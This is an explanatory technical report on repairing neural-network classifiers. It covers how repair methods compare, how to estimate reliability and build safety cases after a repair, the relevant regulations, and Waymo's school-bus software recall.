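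### Robustness and fairness after a repair

You et al. recommend Apricot and Editable Training to engineers who need robustness. Apricot cut the attack success rate from about 77% to 23% on the digits and from about 65% to 21% on CIFAR-10, but the rate rose from about 86% to 92% on the faces and rose slightly on CIFAR-10S. Editable Training never made robustness worse, but only two of its five repairs were usable.

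HUDD made every network easier to attack, possibly because it retrains on few distinct failures. INNER lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 by 11% but raised it on the digits from about 81% to 99.7%. Engineers therefore can't assume that a method that preserved robustness on one network will preserve it on theirs.

The largest effects on fairness look dramatic in relative terms. On UTKFace, INNER reduced the average absolute odds difference between racial groups by 34%, and 3M-DNN, a layer-level method, increased it by 44%. In absolute terms, the measure went from 0.020 to 0.013 and to 0.029. The test set has 1,976 photographs. If the two groups and the two classes are equally common, each rate in the formula rests on about 494 people, and a rate near 90% then has a standard error of about 0.013. The ranking of the two methods may be right, but the size of the effects is very uncertain.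 (The paper's advice to practitioners names DISTRREP as the method to avoid on such data. The study never ran it on the faces, and 3M-DNN is probably meant.)

No method was in the best group on every measure. For a small network, You and colleagues suggest Apricot or Editable Training if time allows, and for a large one, FSGMix or DeepRepair. Where people have learned to work with the old network, they suggest methods that change little, such as REASSURE. Running time can determine which method is practical, since on the digits REASSURE needed 13 seconds and Apricot, which trains 20 extra networks, needed almost 14 hours.

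### Do the methods scale?

Repair worked less well on the more complex networks. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70% on LeNet5 to 2.62% on ResNet18, and Apricot corrupted DenseNet121. Arachne corrected 0.34% of the failures on ImageNet.

You and colleagues conclude that current methods suit small models. The trend is real, but its cause is unclear because each network has its own data set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the digits have ten, so the task gets harder as the network gets larger. The study also ranks the networks by number of layers, although DenseNet121, with 249 layers, has only about 8 million weights, fewer than ResNet18. Repairing a small and a large network for the same task would separate the effect of network size from that of task difficulty. All five networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

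### Letting the old and new networks vote

If the new network gets an image wrong that the old one got right, running both may save the correct answer. You et al. tried five ways of combining them. Soft voting averages the two networks' probabilities. Hard voting takes the most common answer, but two networks that disagree are always tied, so it uses the answer of the more confident one. The other three methods first estimate how reliable each network's confidence is, by adding noise to the inputs, randomly switching off neurons, or rescaling the probabilities using labelled data.

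They tested the combinations on five repaired networks and reported details for one, the face network that Apricot repaired. Regressions, unfairness and attack success all fell, and accuracy stayed fairly high.

Voting can also undo a repair. Suppose the old network gives a closed 4 a 0.1 probability of being a "4" and 0.9 of being a "9", while the repaired network gives 0.6 and 0.4. The averages are 0.35 and 0.65, so the combined prediction is still "9". Voting helps most when the old network was confident about the images that the repair broke. In Ishimoto and colleagues' experiments with Arachne, the repair mostly broke images on which the old network had low confidence, so its vote would have done little to correct them. Running two networks also roughly doubles the computation.

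A more promising use of voting is to combine different repairs. HybridRepair and Apricot corrected largely different images, which suggests that they deal with different faults.

### From test results to failures in use

Even a repair with a clear net gain on the test set can make a system more dangerous. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give the example of a network that reads traffic lights. Taking a red light for green is a safety-critical error, while the opposite mistake only affects performance. Suppose a repair has these effects:

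| | Old network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights read as green | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Green lights read as red | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Failure rate on a test set with equal numbers of each | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Failure rate on a route where 60% of lights are red | 1.32% | 0.64% |
| Dangerous failures on that route, as a share of all lights | 0.12% | 0.24% |

When failures are weighted by the operational profile, the repaired network is still more reliable, but it misses twice as many red lights. If one missed red counts as much as 100 needless stops, the expected harm per light rises from the equivalent of 0.132 needless stops to 0.244. Any such weight is debatable. Setting a separate limit for each kind of failure avoids having to choose one and prevents a large gain in convenience from hiding a loss of safety.

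The profile depends on the users as much as on the network, so the same repair can improve reliability at one site and reduce it at another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models.

### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

If the test images follow the operational profile, the failure count gives an estimate of reliability. With 51 failures in 5,000 images, the repaired digit classifier has an estimated failure probability of 1.02% and a 95% upper bound of about 1.3%. Its chance of reading 100 digits without a failure is about 36%, up from 12% before the repair. At the upper bound, that chance would be about 27%.

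Safety-critical targets are far stricter, and an engineer usually tries to meet them with a test that has no failures. If a network fails on each input independently with probability p, it passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that a network fails on at most 1 input in 10,000, the engineer needs 29,956 tests without a failure. One failure raises this to about 47,000 tests. The avionics target of 10⁻⁹ would require about three billion tests without a failure.

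These numbers rule out the method for most classifiers taken as a whole. A network with a failure probability of 1% has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of processing even 1,000 inputs without a failure. The method is more useful for one rare and dangerous kind of failure, such as reading red as green, or for a complete system whose other parts catch the network's mistakes.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is rarely true of successive video frames. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that a Bayesian assessment does not need this assumption.

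### Why the repair data cannot count

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ holds only if nobody has adjusted the network to the test inputs. Otherwise, a repaired network that had only memorised the 105 failing digits could pass all 5,000 images and seem to support a failure probability below 3/5,000, or 0.06%. So neither the repair images nor the validation images can count as failure-free tests.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often the network will fail in use. Adversarial attacks and searches for clusters of failures are debug testing. They are the right way to fill a repair set, but their failure counts are a poor guide to the failure rate in use, because they deliberately oversample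 inputs on which the network is likely to fail.

Fresh tests can also mislead if the engineer keeps repairing and retesting the network until it passes. A network with a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing all of 29,956 tests. If each repair leaves that probability unchanged and the engineer tests on new inputs each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A report should therefore list the failed attempts too.

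### What the old network's record is worth

Discarding the old network's record after every repair seems wasteful if that network has already handled millions of inputs. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) object in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that a slightly different system's record is still relevant, though a little less so, and that quantifying how much less is the hard part.

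*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to assess a new system that is believed to be no worse than the old one. Let p_A and p_B be the old and new failure probabilities, and let c be the assessor's confidence that p_B ≤ p_A. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require a complete probability distribution for both. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only the few beliefs that the assessor can justify. It considers every distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result.

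If p_A is known exactly and nobody has tested the new system, the worst case is simple. With probability c the new system is only as good as the old one, and otherwise it always fails:

expected p_B ≤ c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1

With p_A = 0.001 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.1009. Almost all of it comes from the 10% of doubt.

Testing removes most of that doubt quickly. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that p_A is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse:

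| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected p_B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

Ten tests are enough to make a hopeless system very unlikely. But no number of tests brings the bound below 0.001, because the assumptions "no worse" and "at most 0.001" allow both the old and new systems to be exactly that bad.

Littlewood and colleagues get below this floor most easily by assuming some chance that the old system is perfect. If that chance is 50%, the bound after 10,000 tests falls to 0.000037. An engineer who has repaired a network can't use this argument, because the old network is known to have failed.

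The alternative is to describe the old system's reliability in full. With an average p_A of 0.001, a particular spread around it and 90% confidence in the improvement, the bound falls to 0.000135 after 100,000 tests, or to 0.000039 with 99% confidence.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that taking what is known about the old system as the starting belief about the new one is too optimistic, even if the new one is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the worst case after 100,000 failure-free tests is 0.000026, while this shortcut gives about 0.000009. The shortcut assumes that the new system might be anywhere in the old one's range, whereas the worst case assumes only as much improvement as the test results require.

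### How confident can an engineer be that a repair is an improvement?

This approach depends on c, but Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified it. For bug fixes in ordinary software, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. That value would not be cautious for a neural network repaired with Arachne, whose repairs caused at least as many misclassifications as they corrected on all three data sets in the table above.

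Counts of corrections and regressions provide a better basis. The only images that matter are those that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly. If the engineer starts with no view about whether such an image is more likely to be a correction or a regression, Apricot's digit repair, with 74 corrections and 20 regressions, gives more than 99.99% confidence that the new network fails less often. DeepRepair, which corrected about 24 digits and broke 18 or 19, gives only about 80%. This works only if the test images follow the operational profile. Images used to set c also shouldn't count towards the failure-free tests.

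Even high confidence in an improvement may not save any testing. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car whose developers are 90% sure that it causes a fatal event on at most 1 mile in 10 billion. They want 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million. Without evidence from an earlier version, the worst case puts the remaining 10% of belief just above the limit. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which takes

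n ≈ ln(19/9) / (10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 75.5 million miles without a fatal event

They then added failure-free miles driven by an earlier version, under several forms of the belief that the new version is no worse. With few old miles, every form required more than 75.5 million new miles. Between 10 million and 1 billion old miles, most forms required fewer new miles as the number of old miles grew. Beyond about 10 billion old miles, the number of new miles required became enormous.

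The last result follows from the stated beliefs, even though it seems absurd. They allow a small chance that the change made the system worse, including a chance that it ruined an excellent system. The better the old record, the more the worst case depends on that possibility. An engineer can rule it out with separate evidence, such as a proof that the repair leaves most inputs unaffected. Showing that the repair changed only a few weights is not enough, since a few weights can affect every output.

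### Estimating reliability from small regions of inputs

Testing on operational data needs a correct label for every input, and labels are expensive. Zhao and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Liverpool, try to get more out of each label by testing many unlabelled inputs close to a labelled one. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct class.
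2. Estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell i, from a sample of operational inputs. These need no labels.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and measure λᵢ, the share that the network misclassifies.
4. Add up the cells, weighted by the profile: λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ. Combine the uncertainties of the separate estimates into an upper bound.

The first step relies on the observation that images of different classes in a collection tend to lie some minimum distance apart, several times larger than the changes usually tested in robustness research. In a demonstration with points in a square, the closest points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers used 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. For the second step, they placed a smooth bump on every observed point and added the bumps together (kernel density estimation).

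Images have far too many dimensions to divide up like this. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each digit to eight numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph to 16, divided the compressed space, and tested only the most probable cells. At the published speeds, this would take about 20 hours for the digits and 43 for the photographs. In the longer paper, Dong and colleagues test a random sample of k regions instead and take a weighted average:

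λ ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the estimated probability of region i

The table shows the results of the original version.

| Data | Failure rate on test set | Average over cells | Average weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
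| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The profile made a clear difference for the digits and for the first set of points, where many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes.

The low estimates for the points are hard to believe. The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If they do, the failure rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of λ, and for the sparse data it is almost ten times higher than the method's estimate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' robustness, but a more likely cause is how the method treats cells that contain no labelled point. It gives each of these cells the class that the network predicts most often there, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts no failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption in regions where the network does very badly. Those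 regions matter after a repair, because a repair can move a class boundary and cause the network to misclassify a whole region consistently.

The upper bounds also look too tight. For the first set of points, the 97.5% bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The published variance of 0.000004 would put the bound at about 0.88%, so the column labeled as variances probably contains standard deviations. Either way, the bound covers only random error in the estimates, not the chance that an assumption is wrong.

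Several other assumptions are open to question. The method treats the errors in different cells as independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify. It also treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, although real images vary more in lighting and camera angle than in random pixel noise. This may explain why the estimate for CIFAR-10 is nearly three times the failure rate on the test set. For images, Dong and colleagues also assume that the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty and ignore the errors in wᵢ and λᵢ.

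The second step is the most useful to an engineer who repairs networks, because the operational profile doesn't depend on the network. The engineer can estimate it once from unlabelled data and use it to weight the test results of every later version. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the estimate from live inputs and watching for sudden changes. When the profile shifts, the old reliability figure no longer applies, even if the network is unchanged.

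## Using a repair as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that a car's emergency brake does not expose pedestrians to unreasonable risk. The engineer splits this claim into narrower ones, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. An assessor looks for gaps, such as a test that left out night driving. A newly discovered failure is also a gap, and the engineer has to show that the repair closes it.

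### An example argument for a pedestrian detector

Suppose the brake relies on a camera network that detects pedestrians, and testers find that it misses 12% of people carrying open umbrellas but only 2% of everyone else. The hazard is that the car hits someone it has not detected. The engineer sorts the misses and finds that the umbrella usually hides the person's head and shoulders. A localisation method then picks out 20 filters that respond to heads and shoulders, and the engineer changes their weights. In 1,000 new encounters with umbrella carriers, the repaired network misses ten. The argument might look like this:

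| Claim | Evidence | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses these people because it relies on seeing heads and shoulders | Groups of similar misses, and the same scenes with the umbrella edited out | Localisation |
| The 20 filters are responsible for that reliance | Repairing random filters from the same layers works much less well | Localisation |
| The repaired network detects umbrella carriers | Ten misses in 1,000 new encounters | Independent test |
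| The repair has not put anyone else at greater risk | Regressions counted separately for children, wheelchair users and other groups | Independent test |
| The whole car brakes in time | Track tests with the new software | Independent test |
| The car usually brakes even if the camera misses someone | A second kind of sensor | System measure (redundancy) |
| The company notices new kinds of miss and can restrict where the car drives | Reports from cars in use, and a procedure for acting on them | System measure (monitoring) |

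Only the first two claims depend on localisation, and the evidence for the others would still be valid if both were false. If the 20 filters had nothing to do with umbrellas, the new test would still show ten misses in 1,000. If it had shown 200, the argument would have failed however accurate the localisation was. The engineer would also be arguing in a circle if they cited the successful repair as proof that the filters were at fault, and then cited the faulty filters as proof that the repair will work elsewhere.

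Localisation is more useful for planning the tests. If the network relies on heads and shoulders, it may also miss people who wear large hoods or carry boxes on their shoulders, so the engineer can collect test images of both.

The suspected cause also matters when the engineer argues that a second sensor will catch what the camera misses. Suppose that sensor is a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The chance that both sensors miss a person is

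P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses | camera misses)

Ten misses in 1,000 put the 95% upper bound on the camera's miss rate at about 1.7%. At that rate, if the lidar misses 2% of umbrella carriers independently of the camera, both sensors miss about 1 person in 2,900. Hidden heads should affect the lidar less, because it can register an obstacle without recognising a person. But if heavy rain is the cause, it may affect both sensors at once. If the lidar misses 20% of the people the camera misses, both miss about 1 in 290. The engineer should measure how often both sensors miss the same person in the rain.

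### Repairing the most dangerous confusions first

As with the traffic lights, the repair that corrects the most errors may not be the safest. Suppose a network reads 40 pedestrians as posts and 200 cars as trucks, and the engineer gives these errors risk levels of 10 and 1. The total risk is 40 × 10 + 200 × 1 = 600. Two repairs are available:

| | Pedestrians read as posts | Cars read as trucks | Total errors | Total risk |
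|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 40 | 200 | 240 | 600 |
| First repair | 45 | 80 | 125 | 530 |
| Second repair | 20 | 230 | 250 | 430 |

The first repair nearly halves the number of errors, but the network then misreads five more pedestrians. The second repair reduces the risk more, even though it slightly increases the number of errors.

DistrRep, the method in *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, uses car companies' risk levels when it merges separate patches. Two patches may change the same weight in opposite directions, so the engineer has to test the combined network again even if each patch worked on its own.

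In experiments on three networks and a set of driving images, DistrRep was more effective than retraining and than repair methods that ignore risk. This result is encouraging, but the companies' requirements shaped both the method and its assessment, which gave DistrRep an advantage over methods with a different goal. Each hazard also needs its own limit, because with the levels in the example, correcting 11 misread cars would outweigh misreading one more pedestrian. You et al. still list repair that protects functions important to human safety as a direction for future research.

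### What the rules require when a learned component changes

The main documents for road vehicles come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Part 8 covers change management, in which engineers record the reason for a change, analyse its effect on safety and decide which tests and documents to redo. If a product was already on the market when an edition was published, engineers following the standard tailor the safety life cycle to the change.

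The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still the published one. ISO lists a twelve-week ballot on a new draft of the eighth part, dated 14 October 2026. A draft of the software part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is also under review by ISO's members. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, a 2024 blog post by the testing and certification company UL Solutions, predicted that the third edition would address artificial intelligence and would not appear before 2027.

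ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as when a neural network misses people carrying umbrellas in camera images. The engineer has to identify the triggering conditions, which are the circumstances that lead to the hazardous behaviour, and then improve the system or restrict its use. Triggering conditions concern the scene in front of the car, so methods such as HUDD, which group the failing images and help to explain them, suit this standard better than a ranking of neurons.

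ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers the risk that a vehicle behaves unsafely because an AI component's output is not good enough. According to ISO, it describes properties that can help build a convincing claim that there is no unreasonable risk. The draft that ISO circulated before publication has a section defining root causes, errors and failures. ISO published the document in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is a step short of a full standard, and marked it for revision in February 2026.

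In the second issue of its machine learning guidance, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to keep training data and models under configuration management, with change control and problem reporting, so that they can reproduce any version. EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications in November 2025. Repairing a network in a certified aircraft also changes the approved design, and the ordinary certification rules classify such changes as minor or major by their effect on airworthiness.

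The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers change a medical device without a new submission if it has already authorised the changes in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their benefits and risks. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals as long as the network still detects at least 95% of tumours in every patient group. Repairing an unforeseen failure may fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer then has to decide whether the repair needs a new submission.

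The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance. This definition does not depend on the number of weights altered, so an unplanned change to 20 weights could be substantial while a planned retraining of the whole network might not be.

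Most of these requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but they cover many medical devices. The 2024 text set August 2026 and August 2027 as the start dates for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company needs to check which date now applies to its product.

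None of these documents requires an engineer to name the neurons or weights behind a failure, though several require a search for causes in a broader sense. ISO 21448 requires engineers to identify triggering conditions. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that presents a risk to investigate the causes immediately. US quality rules for medical devices, which have incorporated the standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require the manufacturer to determine why a product failed to meet its requirements. An explanation such as "the training data contained too few umbrellas" could satisfy all three. Skipping the tests after a repair, however, would probably break at least one of these rules.

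### Why companies rarely use repair tools

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from different fields about how they test networks that keep changing. Practitioners in these interviews raised two objections to repair tools, that their evaluations can't be compared with each other and that repairs may have side effects. Both objections concern missing evidence that a safety assessor would also ask for.

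Many methods are also hard to obtain. You et al. excluded 19 of the 36 repair methods from their comparison because they could not reproduce or adapt them. A car company would face the same problem. Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers confidence in software tools, so the company might also have to qualify a research prototype before relying on its output.

Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked practitioners how they find and fix problems. They have reported only four interviews, all with academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. The answers suggest possible reasons for avoiding repair tools but are weak evidence of how common those reasons are in companies.

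The four often traced bad outputs to badly formatted or poor-quality data, relying on print statements, logs and their own scripts. One found that a network was especially inaccurate on names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, then collected more such names and retrained the network. This repair started from a well-defined group of failures and did not require searching for neurons.

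The interviewees also wanted tools to suggest specific remedies, such as lowering the learning rate, but doubted that one tool could do all the testing, debugging and repairing. One interviewee pointed out that a tool that does more has to make more assumptions, and becomes less useful if any of them fails. This is a particular problem in a safety case, because every assumption behind the evidence becomes part of the argument.

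### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled its software in December 2025 because its driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published Waymo's account of the failure and the repair in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing red lights or folded in its stop arm.

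The software already had features to stop the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the software sometimes wrongly treated the car as blocking the school bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The update had therefore introduced a dangerous failure through the interaction between the changed prediction function and the existing features.

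The first known case occurred on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* says similar incidents had likely already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour that month while analysing a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The fixed software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

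Waymo has not disclosed which component was faulty. The recall report attributes the failure to the changed prediction method, but it does not state whether that method uses a neural network, or whether the fault lay in code, training data or weights. Its "Description of the cause" field is blank. The remedy, as described, changes how the software chooses between two aims, although the failure appeared after a change in prediction. That may have been a sound place for the repair, but outsiders cannot check whether the fault was located correctly. They also cannot judge the tests, because the report mentions "successful validation" without describing it.

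CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* reports that the Austin school district counted five violations in November, after an update meant to solve the problem. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when pupils arrive and leave, until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Such a restriction would have reduced the hazard whether or not the repair worked.

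There is no such doubt about the timing of the January cases. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Ekbatani (2026) reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, even though Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December.

One of these cases had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. (Five cars with ordinary drivers also passed it.) The human check should have made the system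 safer, but it led to the violation. Repairing the software's priorities could not have prevented this as long as the car relied on the worker's answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The recall therefore did not remove the hazard, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each.

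Waymo's overall safety record doesn't show whether the repair worked either. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Cars with that record could still fail repeatedly at school buses, because school buses are a tiny share of what they encounter. Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026 is more relevant, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

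According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA will also examine what caused the incidents that occurred after the fix. If those causes differ from the one Waymo identified in October 2025, the repair may have worked as intended but left other faults that lead to the same violation.
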